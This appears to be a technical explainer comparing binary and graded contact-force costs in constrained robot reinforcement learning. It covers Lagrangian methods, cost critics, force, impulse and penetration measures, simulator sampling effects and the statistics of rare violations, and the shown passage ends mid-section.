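# Binary and graded force costs in constrained robot learning

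## What are binary and graded costs in constrained robot learning?

Constrained robot learning trains a robot by trial and error under an explicit safety limit. The robot receives a reward for progress on its task and, at each step, a separate number called a cost for unsafe behaviour. If the task involves contact, the designer has to decide what cost to assign to it. A binary cost is 1 if a defined violation occurs and 0 otherwise. A graded cost increases with the physical magnitude of the contact, such as its force.

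Suppose a robot arm reaches across a table for a plate. On the way it brushes a cup, with a force that never exceeds 4 newtons (N), about the weight of 400 grams. A moment later it strikes the same cup and the force peaks at 30 N. If the designer treats any collision as a violation, the binary cost is 1 during the brush and 1 during the strike. If the designer sets a threshold of 10 N, above which contact counts as a violation, the binary cost is 0 during the brush and 1 during the strike. A graded cost equal to the force reaches 4 in the brush and 30 in the strike. (Designers can also grade contact by impulse, which is force summed over the time of contact, or by penetration depth, which is how far two bodies overlap in a simulator.)

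### The constrained problem

Reinforcement learning, the usual name for learning by trial and error from a reward, normally starts from a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward. A policy is a rule that picks actions from states, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function c and a budget d, the highest expected total cost that the trained policy is allowed. Write J_R(π) for the expected total reward of policy π and J(π) for its expected total cost. The problem is then:

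maximise J_R(π) subject to J(π) ≤ d

A CMDP can have several cost functions, each with its own budget. The totals can cover an episode of fixed length, where every step counts equally, or an unlimited future, where a discount factor γ slightly below 1 gives later steps less weight. The budget d is in the units of the cost the designer chose.

Because J is an expectation, the constraint limits the average cost over episodes. With d = 25, a policy that incurs no cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 250 in the tenth meets the limit exactly. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei list other constraints that fit the same framework: a limit on the probability that total cost exceeds some level, a limit on the expected cost of the worst fraction of outcomes, and a separate limit for each state. Their experiments limit the expected total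 cost.

Ray and colleagues give two reasons for constraining harmful contact instead of subtracting a penalty for it from the reward. First, a designer cannot work out before training which penalty weight will produce the desired level of safety. Too small a weight leaves the robot unsafe, and too large a weight may stop it from learning anything. Second, a fixed weight does not address safety during training. With a constraint, the designer states the safety requirement directly and the training procedure sets the weight.

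### The Lagrangian method and the cost critic

The Lagrangian method is one such procedure. It turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one with an adjustable weight λ ≥ 0, the multiplier:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J(π) − d)

Training raises L by changing the policy and lowers L by changing the multiplier. For the policy, the term λd is a constant, so the update works with the reward minus the multiplier times the cost, r − λc, at each step. For the multiplier, the slope of L is −(J − d), and a small step downhill gives the rule

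λ ← max(0, λ + η(J − d))

where η is a step size and the maximum keeps λ from going negative. Take d = 25, η = 0.01 and λ = 0.5. If the current policy has an expected cost of 40, the multiplier rises by 0.01 × 15 to 0.65. If the next policy brings the cost down to 15, the multiplier falls by 0.01 × 10 to 0.55. It keeps rising for as long as the robot is over budget, and it can fall all the way to zero if the robot stays under.

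The policy and the multiplier should not update at the same pace. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018), the policy learns on a faster timescale than the multiplier. The method is also sensitive to the multiplier's starting value and step size. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, a suite of simulated safety tasks, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) start the multiplier of their single-agent Lagrangian algorithms at 0.001. They warn that a high starting value may interfere with the task, while a low one delays the search for safe behaviour. Too large a step size for the multiplier makes training oscillate, and too small a step size slows it down.

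The method also does not guarantee that the finished policy will respect the budget. Tessler and colleagues prove convergence to a policy within budget, but they assume that every local minimum of the expected cost is within budget. Without an assumption of this kind, a robot can settle on behaviour that is still over budget but that no small change improves. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) state in *GUARD*, another benchmark of safe learning algorithms, that the Lagrangian algorithm they test has no theoretical guarantee of satisfying the constraints.

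To improve the policy, the training procedure needs some idea of which actions lead to cost later on. A cost critic supplies it. This is a learned estimate, usually a neural network, of the cost still to come from a given state. Zhao and colleagues define the quantity it estimates by taking the ordinary value function and putting cost where the reward was:

V_C(s) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … | the robot starts in s and follows π]

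The same substitution gives Q_C(s, a), the expected cost after taking action a in state s. The cost advantage, Q_C(s, a) − V_C(s), measures how much more cost an action brings than the policy's average behaviour in that state. If the arm is swinging towards the cup, V_C should be high before contact, and an action that slows the arm should have a negative cost advantage.

A critic learns from a recursion in which the value of a state equals the cost of the present step plus γ times the value of the next state. Each step therefore gives a training target before the episode ends. A separate cost critic is common but optional. Tessler and colleagues train one critic on the combined quantity r − λc and update the multiplier from sampled totals of the original constraint. The drawback of a single critic is that its targets shift whenever λ changes, whereas a separate cost critic estimates a quantity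 that does not include λ.

### Four cost formulas and one force trace

Let F be the contact force at a step and f the threshold. The excess is the amount by which F is above f, and it is zero when F is below f. Four formulas cover the main cases:

- Binary: c = 1 if F > f, otherwise 0
- Linear: c = F
- Hinge: c = max(0, F − f), which is the excess
- Squared hinge: c = max(0, F − f)², which is the excess squared

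The last three costs are graded. The linear cost does not depend on the threshold and increases with every newton of force. The hinge and squared hinge costs are zero up to the threshold, like the binary cost, and then increase with force.

The table shows all four applied to the arm and the cup, with f = 10 N. The arm brushes the cup in steps 2 and 3 and strikes it in steps 5 to 7.

| Step | Force F (N) | Binary | Linear | Hinge | Squared hinge |
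|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 12 | 1 | 12 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 30 | 1 | 30 | 20 | 400 |
| 7 | 15 | 1 | 15 | 5 | 25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 3 | 64 | 27 | 429 |

The totals cannot all be compared directly because the binary total of 3 is a count of steps, the linear and hinge totals are in newtons, and the squared hinge total is in newtons squared. Only the linear total includes the brush, which contributes 7 of the 64 newtons. The peak of the strike, at step 6, makes up one third of the binary total, a little under half of the linear total, about three quarters of the hinge total and 93% of the squared hinge total.

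A cost critic trained on this trace alone, without discounting, would have to predict a remaining cost of 3, 57, 27 or 429 just before step 5, depending on the formula, and 1, 15, 5 or 25 just before step 7. In practice, a critic averages over many episodes, some of which contain no strike, so its estimates need not match the remaining cost of any single trace.

The designer who treats any collision as a violation sets f = 0. The binary total then rises to 5, since both steps of the brush now count. The hinge cost equals the linear cost, at 64, and the squared hinge total becomes 1,294. Two designers can therefore both use a binary cost on this trace and disagree about whether the brush was a violation, because they can choose different values of f.

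### Where the two kinds of cost came from

Graded penalties on robot behaviour predate the benchmarks that made binary costs familiar, but they were usually part of the reward. Tessler and colleagues describe a standard simulated task in which a humanoid robot learns to walk. The reward increases with forward speed and with staying upright, and decreases with energy use and with how hard the feet hit the floor. The foot penalty is effectively a graded contact cost. Each term has a hand-picked coefficient, and the task does not define an acceptable level of impact.

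Tessler and colleagues moved a graded quantity out of the reward and into a constraint to prolong the life of a robot's motors. The cost at each step was the amount of torque, or turning force, that the robot applied, and the constraint capped the average torque at 25%. They compared their adaptive multiplier with fixed penalty weights on six simulated robots. A weight of 0.1 brought the two-legged Walker2d down to 13.6% torque but left the Swimmer at 32.8%, well over the limit. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, the same weight met the limit but reduced the reward from 2,989.5 to −0.4, so the robot had in effect stopped doing its task. The adaptive multiplier gave HalfCheetah a reward of 1,547.1 at 26.7% torque, slightly over the limit. It also slightly exceeded the limit on two of the other robots.

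Torque measures how hard the motors work, and a robot can apply a lot of it without touching anything. The experiment is therefore an early example of a graded cost in constrained learning, but not of a contact cost. The same 2018 work also includes a binary constraint. In a grid world modelled on a Mars rover, crashing into a rock ends the episode, and the constraint limits the probability of a crash to 1% in one version and 50% in another.

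Binary costs build on an established definition of safety, which Ray and colleagues trace to work from 2008. Under this definition, people label the states of an environment as safe or unsafe, and a robot is safe if it never enters an unsafe one. Several later research groups compared learning methods by counting how often a robot entered an undesired state during training. A binary cost combines the labels and the count by assigning 1 to each unsafe step, so the total cost is the number of unsafe steps.

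In 2019 Ray and colleagues, then at OpenAI, built the convention into their benchmark, Safety Gym, which has three simulated robots that navigate cluttered spaces to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. In 18 of its 27 environments the robot must also avoid circular hazard zones on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Costs are binary indicators by default, equal to 1 if the robot has done the unsafe thing and 0 if it has not. Users can configure them differently, but every benchmark environment uses the indicator form.

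Safety Gym reports a separate cost for each kind of unsafe element and a total, which can be either the sum of those costs or a 0-or-1 flag for whether any of them was above zero. If a robot stands in a hazard zone while touching a vase, the sum is 2 and the flag is 1. Ray and colleagues used the flag in their experiments, which combined all the safety requirements into one constraint. They set d = 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, which allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. They measured safety over a whole training run by the cost rate, which is all the costs incurred divided by the number of steps. They argue that a lower rate means fewer unsafe things happened, which is literally true when the cost is a 0-or-1 flag.

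The benchmark results also supported pairing such costs with the Lagrangian method. On a scale where PPO, an ordinary unconstrained learner, scores 1, the Lagrangian version of PPO exceeded the budget by an average of 0.026 across the 18 constrained environments, while Constrained Policy Optimization exceeded it by 0.593. But the Lagrangian version performed worse on the tasks, with an average return of 0.24 against 0.784. Ray and colleagues published these figures as baselines for later work, and anyone who compared a new algorithm with them on the standard environments also adopted the indicator costs.

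Later benchmarks built on Safety Gym and mostly kept its form of cost. Ji and colleagues kept the budget of 25 but objected to the binary indicator. They reproduce the lines of Safety Gym's code in which a setting called constrain_indicator replaces any cost above zero with 1. They complain that this discards information, since a robot that sends a vase flying gets the same cost as one that barely moves it. The lines also imply that Safety Gym had a graded option from the start, at least for any element whose underlying cost varied in size, because turning the setting off would leave the original numbers unchanged.

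Ji and colleagues nevertheless wrote largely binary cost formulas for their own tasks. The cost is 1 when a robot leaves the permitted strip in a circling task, or when a robotic finger joint bends beyond its permitted range. The velocity tasks are less clear. The main text describes the cost as the robot's speed, which would make it graded, but the appendix defines it as 1 when speed exceeds a limit and 0 otherwise. The project's documentation page, Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity*, matches the appendix, so the binary reading is very probably right.

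Zhao and colleagues extended Safety Gym with robot arms, drones and hazards that chase the robot. They say the robot is penalised for entering a forbidden zone or touching a forbidden object, but they give no formula linking the penalty to how hard it touches the object. They also criticise Safety Gym for simplifying contact and leaving out realistic effects such as objects bouncing off one another. Their own tasks still mainly involve locomotion, and they list safety in contact-rich tasks as future work.

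## What does a graded cost measure: force, impulse or penetration depth?

The linear, hinge and squared hinge costs all take contact force as their input, but the same formulas could take an impulse, a penetration depth or the rate at which force increases. Research on falling robots, which has dealt with hard impacts for longer than most of the field, has not settled on one measure. *Learning Arm-Assisted Fall Damage Reduction and Recovery for Legged Mobile Manipulators* (2023) lists earlier attempts to minimise momentum change, impact force, acceleration and combinations of these.

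### One collision on two surfaces

Suppose an arm moving at 0.5 m/s hits a surface with an effective mass of 1 kg, which is the inertia the arm presents at the point of contact. The surface behaves like an undamped spring, so it returns all the energy and the arm rebounds at 0.5 m/s. Write m for the mass, v for the speed and k for the stiffness of the spring. The arm stops moving inwards when all its kinetic energy has gone into the spring, at the depth x where ½mv² = ½kx². The other quantities follow:

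- Penetration depth: x = v√(m/k)
- Peak force: kx = v√(km)
- Contact time: π√(m/k), half a cycle of the spring's oscillation
- Fastest increase in force: kv, at first touch
- Impulse: 2mv, because the velocity changes from v inwards to v outwards

The table gives the results for a soft surface and for one that is 100 times stiffer.

| Quantity | k = 10,000 N/m | k = 1,000,000 N/m |
|---|---|---|
| Peak force | 50 N | 500 N |
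| Fastest increase in force | 5,000 N/s | 500,000 N/s |
| Penetration depth | 5 mm | 0.5 mm |
| Contact time | 31 ms | 3 ms |
| Impulse | 1 N·s | 1 N·s |

A cost based on force is ten times higher for the contact with the stiff surface, while a cost based on penetration depth is ten times higher for the contact with the soft surface. A cost based on impulse is the same for both.

The disagreement comes entirely from the change in stiffness. If the surface and the mass stay the same and only the speed varies, then force, its rate of increase, depth and impulse are all proportional to v, so ranking collisions by any of them gives the same order. A designer who trains a robot to handle one kind of object can therefore choose among them fairly freely. The choice matters more when the robot touches both padding and bare metal, or when contacts differ in mass or duration.

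### Peak force and its rate of increase

Peak force is the natural measure if something could crack, bruise or bend once the load exceeds a limit. It doesn't measure how long the load lasts. A 4 kg mass at 0.25 m/s hits the soft surface with the same 50 N peak as the 1 kg mass at 0.5 m/s, but the contact lasts twice as long and delivers an impulse of 2 N·s.

Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ContactRL*, used force to train an arm to pick small objects out of a human hand. They set a limit F_τ of 50 N and added a term to the reward that depends on the normal force F_N, the part of the contact force perpendicular to the hand. They write the term as two cases, one below the limit and one above it, but both simplify to the same expression:

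safety reward = F_τ − F_N during contact, and 0 otherwise

A 10 N touch earns a reward of 40, and a 60 N touch earns −10. The limit sets where the reward changes sign, but each extra newton lowers the reward by the same amount on either side of it. With no safety term, the robot exceeded 50 N in 52% of simulated trials. Adding the term at a weight of 1 reduced this to 13%, and doubling the weight while adding two terms for smoother, better-paced motion reduced it to 0.2%.

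On the real robot, Mulkana and colleagues also capped the gripper's kinetic energy at 0.30 joules, which they argue keeps the force under 50 N. The spring formulas suggest that this depends on stiffness, because peak force equals √(2Ek) for energy E and stiffness k. At 0.30 joules, the force reaches 50 N at a stiffness of about 4,200 N/m and is higher on anything stiffer. Measured forces stayed below 10 N, well under that limit, in all 360 handovers with 12 participants, but the cap would be a weaker guarantee if the gripper hit something stiff, such as a table.

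Force also says nothing about which part takes the blow. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeFall*, trained a humanoid robot to fall with less damage, and they handled this with weights. For each body part i in contact, their penalty starts from a hinge in newtons:

w_i · max(0, f_i − m_i g)

Subtracting the gravitational load m_i g from the contact force f_i isolates the dynamic part of the force. The weight w_i is 1,000 for fragile parts such as the head and hands, 1 for parts such as the shoulders, and 0.5 for robust ones such as the torso. An excess of 100 N therefore counts as 100,000 on the head and 50 on the torso. The full penalty averages these values over the parts in contact and adds 0.3 times the largest.

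The rate at which force increases differs between the two surfaces by a factor of 100, which is more than force itself differs. This rate is a suitable measure when the robot has to push hard but should build up to it. *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Zambelli and colleagues, 2019) defines impact as the increase in sensed force from one time step to the next. A large steady force adds nothing to this measure. The measure is also less distinct from peak force than it looks, because if force rises once from zero and then falls, the increases add up to the peak.

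### Impulse

Impulse equals the change in momentum that a contact causes. It measures how much motion the contact stops or reverses, but not how abruptly.

Kumar, Ha and Liu (2017), in *Learning a Unified Control Policy for Safe Falling*, made impulse the whole objective. Their robot, a humanoid 34.6 cm tall, receives a reward of 1/(1 + j) each time a hand or foot meets the ground, where j is the impulse of that contact:

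j = −ẏ / (1/M + d²/I)

In this formula, ẏ is the vertical velocity of the hand or foot just before impact (negative when it moves down), M and I are the mass and rotational inertia of a simplified body, and d is the horizontal distance from the contact to the centre of mass. When d = 0, the formula reduces to mass times speed, so a 1 kg body landing at 0.5 m/s has j = 0.5 N·s. This is half the value in the spring example because here the contact point comes to rest without a rebound. The formula does not include stiffness, so a landing on concrete and a landing on a mat get the same reward. Kumar and colleagues wanted to reduce the largest impulse in a fall, so their learning rule uses the lowest future reward instead of the sum of future rewards, which means a single hard contact can determine the value of the whole fall.

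Summing a linear force cost over an episode and multiplying by the step length gives an impulse, even though the designer wrote the cost in newtons. The total therefore cannot distinguish the soft contact from the stiff one, since both have the same impulse. It also penalizes long, gentle contact. A robot that leans on a table with 5 N for one second accumulates 5 N·s, five times as much as either collision.

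A threshold on impulse can exclude some of these light contacts. lav2, a code library with penalty functions for the Isaac Lab simulator, has a contact-impulse penalty that can return the sum of the impulse above a threshold, 1 if any impulse exceeds the threshold, or the total impulse. The example in its documentation penalises landings above 50 N·s, the impulse on a 10 kg robot that hits the ground at 5 m/s and does not bounce.

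Which of two robot controllers appears safer can depend on whether force or impulse is measured. In simulated falls, Meng and colleagues compared their policy after its first stage of training with a simple damping mode, in which the joints only resist motion. The partly trained policy had a lower peak force (2,768 N against 3,138 N) but a higher impulse (370 N·s against 220.4 N·s). The finished policy was better than damping mode on both measures, but the improvement was much larger for force (59% lower) than for impulse (18% lower). On the real robot, they measured only impulse, which fell by 22.1%, from 367.1 to 286.1 N·s.

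These impulse figures need some caution because an impulse depends on the time window over which force is summed. Meng and colleagues used a 100 ms window on the real robot. For the simulation, they define impulse as the largest value within a single time step, which is hard to reconcile with their numbers. Their controller runs at 200 Hz, so a simulation step should last 5 ms at most. The finished policy's 180.7 N·s would then require an average force of about 36,000 N, roughly 28 times the peak contact force they report for it. They also call this quantity "cumulative impulse", so the simulation window was probably longer than one step.

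### Penetration depth

Solid bodies in a simulator can overlap, and many simulators use the depth of the overlap to compute the contact force. In *TacSL* (2024), a library for simulating touch sensors, the force is stiffness times depth plus damping times the speed at which the depth grows, and it cannot fall below zero. The MuJoCo simulator also treats contact as a spring and damper. *Haptic Perception via the Dynamics of Flexible Body* (2025) explains that the user sets the stiffness, the damping and a third parameter called impedance, which scales how strongly the contact resists. Two engineers who simulate the same robot hitting the same table can therefore get different depths if they choose different settings.

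Some simulators do not model this compression. They use rigid contact models, which *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) describes as assuming infinite stiffness. As stiffness approaches infinity in the spring formulas, penetration depth and contact time shrink to zero and peak force grows without limit, while impulse stays finite. Any overlap that still appears in a rigid model is numerical error.

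Depth is consequently a doubtful measure of harm but a useful measure of whether to believe the simulation. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *IndustReal*, used it for this purpose when they trained an arm to insert pegs into holes with 0.5 to 0.6 mm of clearance. A robot can earn reward by exploiting bad collision physics, for example by pushing the peg partly through the wall of the hole, and the resulting behaviour is unlikely to work on real parts. For each episode, Tang and colleagues sampled 1,000 points on or inside the peg and recorded d, the greatest depth in millimetres that any of them reached inside the other part. They then applied two rules:

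- If d exceeds 1 mm, leave the episode's return out of the policy update.
- Otherwise, multiply the return by 1 − tanh(d/ε), where ε is a chosen length.

The multiplier is 1 with no overlap and falls to 0.24 when d equals ε. With both rules, the robot succeeded in 84.9% to 87.6% of simulated trials, depending on how much overlap a successful trial could have. With either rule alone, or with neither, it succeeded in no more than 40%. This is good evidence that overlap harms learning in tight assembly. It does not show that deeper overlap means more damage, and the spring example suggests the reverse can be true, since the 1 mm rule would discard the 50 N contact, at 5 mm, and keep the 500 N contact, at 0.5 mm. The multiplier penalizes overlap only when the return is positive, because shrinking a negative return improves it.

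Using simulated force instead of penetration depth does not avoid the problem, because errors in overlap become errors in force. Meng and colleagues found that the meshes of neighbouring body parts overlapped slightly where the real parts fit together precisely, and that the physics solver produced enormous forces with no physical counterpart. They excluded contacts between neighbouring parts from the force penalty and used joint reaction forces there instead. In *Force Map* (2023), a project to predict contact forces from images, the forces from the PyBullet simulator changed with the structure of an object's mesh and with subtle differences in contact, so the researchers smoothed them in space and averaged them over time before using them.

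### How sampling changes the cost

A robot's policy usually picks actions less often than the simulator updates the physics. For example, *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (He and Deng, 2026) runs the physics at 120 Hz and the policy at 60 Hz, so each 16.7 ms policy step contains two 8.3 ms physics substeps. The 3 ms contact from the spring example can fit inside one substep.

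The simulator cannot report the 500 N peak in that case. According to *ComFree-Sim* (2026), mainstream simulators detect a collision, compute an impulse and a new velocity, and move the bodies forward. *Data-Augmented Contact Model for Rigid Body Simulation* (2018) states that the pressure between two surfaces may vary during the step, but only its total effect enters the calculation. The force has to be calculated by dividing the impulse by the length of the substep, which for the stiff contact gives 1 N·s / 8.3 ms = 120 N. The soft contact lasts four substeps and gives readings of about 20, 46, 42 and 12 N.

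The designer then has to reduce the two readings in each policy step to one number. The table shows the total linear cost of each contact under four rules, assuming the solver computes the impulse correctly and each contact begins at the start of a policy step.

| Rule within each policy step | Soft contact | Stiff contact |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the substeps | 60 N | 60 N |
| Sum of the substeps | 120 N | 120 N |
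| Maximum of the substeps | 88 N | 120 N |
| Last substep only | 58 N | 0 N |

Averaging and summing the substep forces both give a cost proportional to impulse, which is the same for the two contacts. Taking the maximum ranks them correctly but reduces a tenfold difference in peak force to a factor of 1.4. Recording only the last substep misses the stiff contact, although the same contact 8.3 ms later would have produced a cost of 120 N.

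The cost can also depend on the physics rate. At 240 Hz the stiff contact still fits within one substep, and its reading doubles to 240 N. The sum doubles for both contacts, while the average stays at 60 N. A designer who raises the physics rate for accuracy may therefore double the cost of an unchanged collision. The maximum approaches the true 500 N only when the substeps are much shorter than the contact. Short steps also help spring-based contact models, because long steps distort the motion itself. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025) found such errors in MuJoCo, and a smaller step reduced them in a simple test case.

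With a hinge cost, the result also depends on whether the designer averages before or after computing the excess over the threshold. If the threshold is 100 N, averaging first gives 60 N for the stiff contact, so the excess is zero. Computing the excess in each substep and then averaging gives a cost of 10 N. He and Deng use the second order, averaging a squared hinge over the two substeps, but they use the maximum to decide whether the peg is in contact.

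In simulation software, these choices are settings that are easy to overlook. In a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Interpenetration of objects and incoherent force measurement with physx engine*, a user lists a setting that collects contacts on all substeps, only on the last one, or never. The user also measured one task with three kinds of force sensor, and the readings disagreed. Mulkana and colleagues give their simulation frequency as "1/60 Hz", which presumably means a step of 1/60 of a second. At that step length, the 500 N contact would be recorded as 60 N, only just over their limit, so their simulated peak forces may be closer to averages over a step.

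Filtering has a similar effect. *InsertAnything* (2026), a method for training precise insertion in simulation, smooths the force signal to stabilise learning. A moving average over 100 ms would give a reading of 10 N for both spring contacts. Smoothing is reasonable for a signal that guides the robot's movements, but a cost computed from the smoothed signal would miss the peak it is meant to penalise.

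### What a binary cost avoids and what it still needs

With a binary cost, the designer does not have to decide how much worse 500 N is than 120 N, and the simulator only has to put the force on the correct side of the threshold. A spurious force of a million newtons from overlapping meshes adds 1 to a binary cost but a million to a linear one. It is still a false violation, though, and a mesh that produces one at every step would use up the cost budget.

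The threshold needs a physical quantity and a sampling rule, just as a graded cost does. If the limit is 100 N and the physics runs at 120 Hz, the stiff contact is a violation under the maximum rule but acceptable under the averaging rule. With a limit of 150 N, it is acceptable under both, despite a true peak of 500 N. Keeping a record of recent forces is a partial remedy. In Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.terminations*, the illegal_contact rule ends the episode when a contact force in the stored history exceeds a threshold, so it can detect a short contact between two policy steps. However, the history contains only the forces the simulator reported.

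A designer can define a collision by geometry instead of force, which removes the need for a threshold in newtons. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), an arm has to reach a goal among pillars, and the collision flag is 1 whenever the tip of the arm is inside a pillar's outline and within its height. The pillars have no physical body in the simulator, so the tip passes through them, and each step inside adds a penalty of 0.2. Because the penalty is counted per step, it depends on the tip's speed. At 60 steps per second, crossing a pillar 10 cm wide takes 12 steps at 0.5 m/s and 6 steps at 1 m/s. The faster crossing therefore incurs half the penalty, although it would be more violent with a real pillar.

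The spring contacts show the same reversal. If each policy step with any contact counts as a violation, the 50 N contact has a cost of 2 and the 500 N contact has a cost of 1, because the arm touches the soft surface for longer. Counting each collision once, regardless of duration, would make the two costs equal.

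## How often does each cost tell the robot anything?

A binary cost is sparse, meaning zero on nearly every step, whenever violations are rare. A hinge cost with the same threshold is just as sparse because it is zero on exactly the same steps, even though graded costs have a reputation for being dense.

In the force trace of the arm and the cup, the binary, hinge and squared hinge costs are non-zero in the same three steps, while the linear cost and a binary cost with a threshold of zero are both non-zero in five. The force at which a cost starts therefore determines how often the robot receives a non-zero cost, and grading determines only how large that cost is.

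To get a denser signal, a designer has to start the cost earlier, for example with a hinge that begins at 5 N when the real limit is 10 N, or put a cost on all contact. Neither change helps before contact begins. *SB-TRPO* (2025), a method for training under strict safety constraints, had difficulty reaching perfect safety in navigation tasks where the cost is 1 only if the robot touches a hazard, since most updates contain little information about near misses. A hinge on contact force would have the same problem, because a robot that misses a vase by a millimetre applies no force to it.

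### How many episodes an estimate needs

The Lagrangian method compares an estimate of expected cost with the budget, and rare violations make that estimate noisy. Suppose a violation ends the episode and occurs with probability p. The binary total is then 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so it has mean p and variance p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the square of the mean gives the relative variance:

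binary: p(1 − p)/p² = 1/p − 1

For the hinge cost, let m be the mean excess given a violation, and let v be the standard deviation of that excess divided by m. The mean cost per episode is pm and the mean of its square is pm²(1 + v²). The variance is therefore pm²(1 + v²) − p²m², and dividing by p²m² gives:

hinge: (1 + v²)/p − 1

An average over N episodes has a relative standard error of √(relative variance / N), so a 10% error requires N to be 100 times the relative variance. With p = 1%, that means 9,900 episodes for the binary cost and 19,900 for a hinge cost with v = 1. The two relative variances are equal only when every violation has the same excess (v = 0), and any variation in severity makes the mean of the hinge cost harder to estimate.

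The comparison is less clear if the episode continues after a violation. The binary total then counts unsafe steps, so it also varies between violating episodes. The second formula therefore applies to it too, with v measuring the variation in the count. The gap could narrow or reverse, depending on how the counts and forces vary.

To see the effect of a lower starting point, suppose half of all episodes contain a single contact, whose force follows an exponential distribution with a mean of about 2.6 N. About 2% of contacts then exceed 10 N, so about 1% of episodes contain such a contact. With this distribution, v is 1 for both the force and its excess over any threshold.

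| Cost | Episodes with non-zero cost | Episodes needed for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, above 10 N | 1% | 9,900 |
| Hinge, above 10 N | 1% | 19,900 |
| Squared hinge, above 10 N | 1% | 59,900 |
| Binary, any contact | 50% | 100 |
| Linear, any contact | 50% | 300 |

Starting at first contact reduces the number of episodes needed by a factor of 99 for the binary cost and 66 for the graded one. Grading increases the number in both cases. The linear cost is easier to estimate, but it measures a different quantity. About 90% of its expected value comes from contacts below 10 N, so a precise estimate gives little information about violations, and a robot trained on this cost may learn to avoid contact altogether.

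Training usually updates the multiplier after far fewer than 9,900 episodes. If each update uses 100 episodes and p is 1%, then 37% of updates contain no violation. In those updates the estimated cost is zero and the multiplier falls, even if the budget allows violations in only 0.5% of episodes, half the policy's rate. This happens equally often with a binary cost and with a hinge cost at the same threshold.

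### What rare violations do to the cost critic

A cost critic's target for each transition, or recorded step, is the cost of that step plus the critic's discounted estimate for the next state. If these estimates start near zero, only the violating transitions have targets far from zero. A critic that predicts zero everywhere then has a low average error, even though it is badly wrong about the few states where violations occur.

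Cost also spreads slowly to earlier states. Suppose the arm strikes the cup at step 20. An update on that transition raises the estimate for step 20, but the estimate for step 19 can rise only when training next uses the transition from step 19. Raising the estimate for step 10 takes ten such updates, in order from step 19 back to step 10. If the critic stores a separate value for every state, and training draws random batches of 256 from 40,000 transitions, each transition comes up about once in 156 updates, so moving the cost back ten steps would take about 1,560 updates.

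A neural network is usually faster, because raising the estimate for one state also raises it for similar ones, including some that are safe. Targets that sum costs over many steps also reach further back in one update, but they are noisier. None of this depends on whether the cost is binary or graded, as long as the threshold is the same.

Another way to deal with the problem is to change the data. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) describes a signal that is non-zero only at the end of an episode, and only if the system has reached its target, which can make learning slow or unstable. Training therefore began from random starting states, with the aim of reaching the target safely as often as possible, and then moved to the real starting state. The resulting routes were conservative, possibly because of this order of training.

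### Force violations in a maze

Violations can be rare in contact-rich manipulation. For example, Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2024), in *SRL-VIC*, trained a robot arm to move a peg through a maze by touch, without vision. The cost is binary and depends on whether the measured force exceeds a threshold. The robot has to touch the walls to find its way, so a cost on all contact would have penalised it for doing the task.

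The robot uses a safety critic, which is a cost critic that rates an action before the robot carries it out:

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

The factor 1 − c stops the recursion at a violation, so the true value lies between 0 and 1. A violation that is certain to happen k steps ahead has a risk of γᵏ. If the risk of a proposed action is too high, a separate recovery policy chooses another action.

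Zhang and colleagues trained the critic before the task, on data from a script that placed the peg near one of six points in a simulated maze and pushed it in a random direction. The script was meant to produce collisions, but Zhang's later doctoral thesis, *Towards Safe Embodied Intelligence* (2026), reports that only 185 of its 40,018 transitions (0.46%) contained a violation. Pre-training used 10,000 updates with batches of 256. If the batches were uniform random draws, they contained 1.2 violations on average, and about 31% contained none.

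The critic's predicted risk still tended to rise with the measured force, the length of the intended movement and the stiffness of the arm. The training label was binary, but the critic's inputs included six force and torque readings, so it could learn that a push is riskier when the arm is already pressing hard. Zhang and colleagues left the peg's position out of these inputs to stop the critic from memorising where the walls were, so it had no direct way to distinguish a wall one millimetre ahead from open space.

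The thesis also describes a later system, Bresa, with a threshold of 30 N. Violations were far more common in its pre-training data, making up 6,034 of 50,000 transitions (12%). A batch of 256 would contain about 31. The two scripts sampled movements differently, so the cause of the higher rate is unclear from these figures.

Bresa uses a safety discount of γ = 0.675 and switches to the recovery policy when the risk exceeds 0.45. Under the recursion above, a violation that is certain to occur in two steps has a risk of 0.46, just over the threshold, and one that is certain to occur in three steps has a risk of 0.31. The cost therefore has to spread back only two steps in the critic, which makes learning easier but gives the robot little warning.

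During Bresa's training on the task, an average of 165.6 of the 500 episodes in each run (33%) ended in a violation, over 12 runs. The average was 271.1 for a version that checked risk only when choosing each action and not while carrying it out. At a rate of 33%, about 200 episodes are enough to estimate the violation rate with a relative standard error of about 10%. The best trained policy had 2 violations in 200 test runs, and at that rate of 1%, 200 runs give a relative standard error of about 70%. The same number of episodes therefore becomes much less informative as the robot becomes safer. On the physical robot, Zhang recorded no violations in ten runs, which at 95% confidence is still compatible with a true rate of up to 26%.

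### Spreading one label over many steps

A cost can be made denser without measuring force more finely. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, spread a binary label over the steps that led to the violation. Their policy trains offline, learning from a fixed set of recorded episodes without trying new actions. A monitor cuts off each unsafe episode at the first violation, leaving a cost of 1 at the last step and zeros before it.

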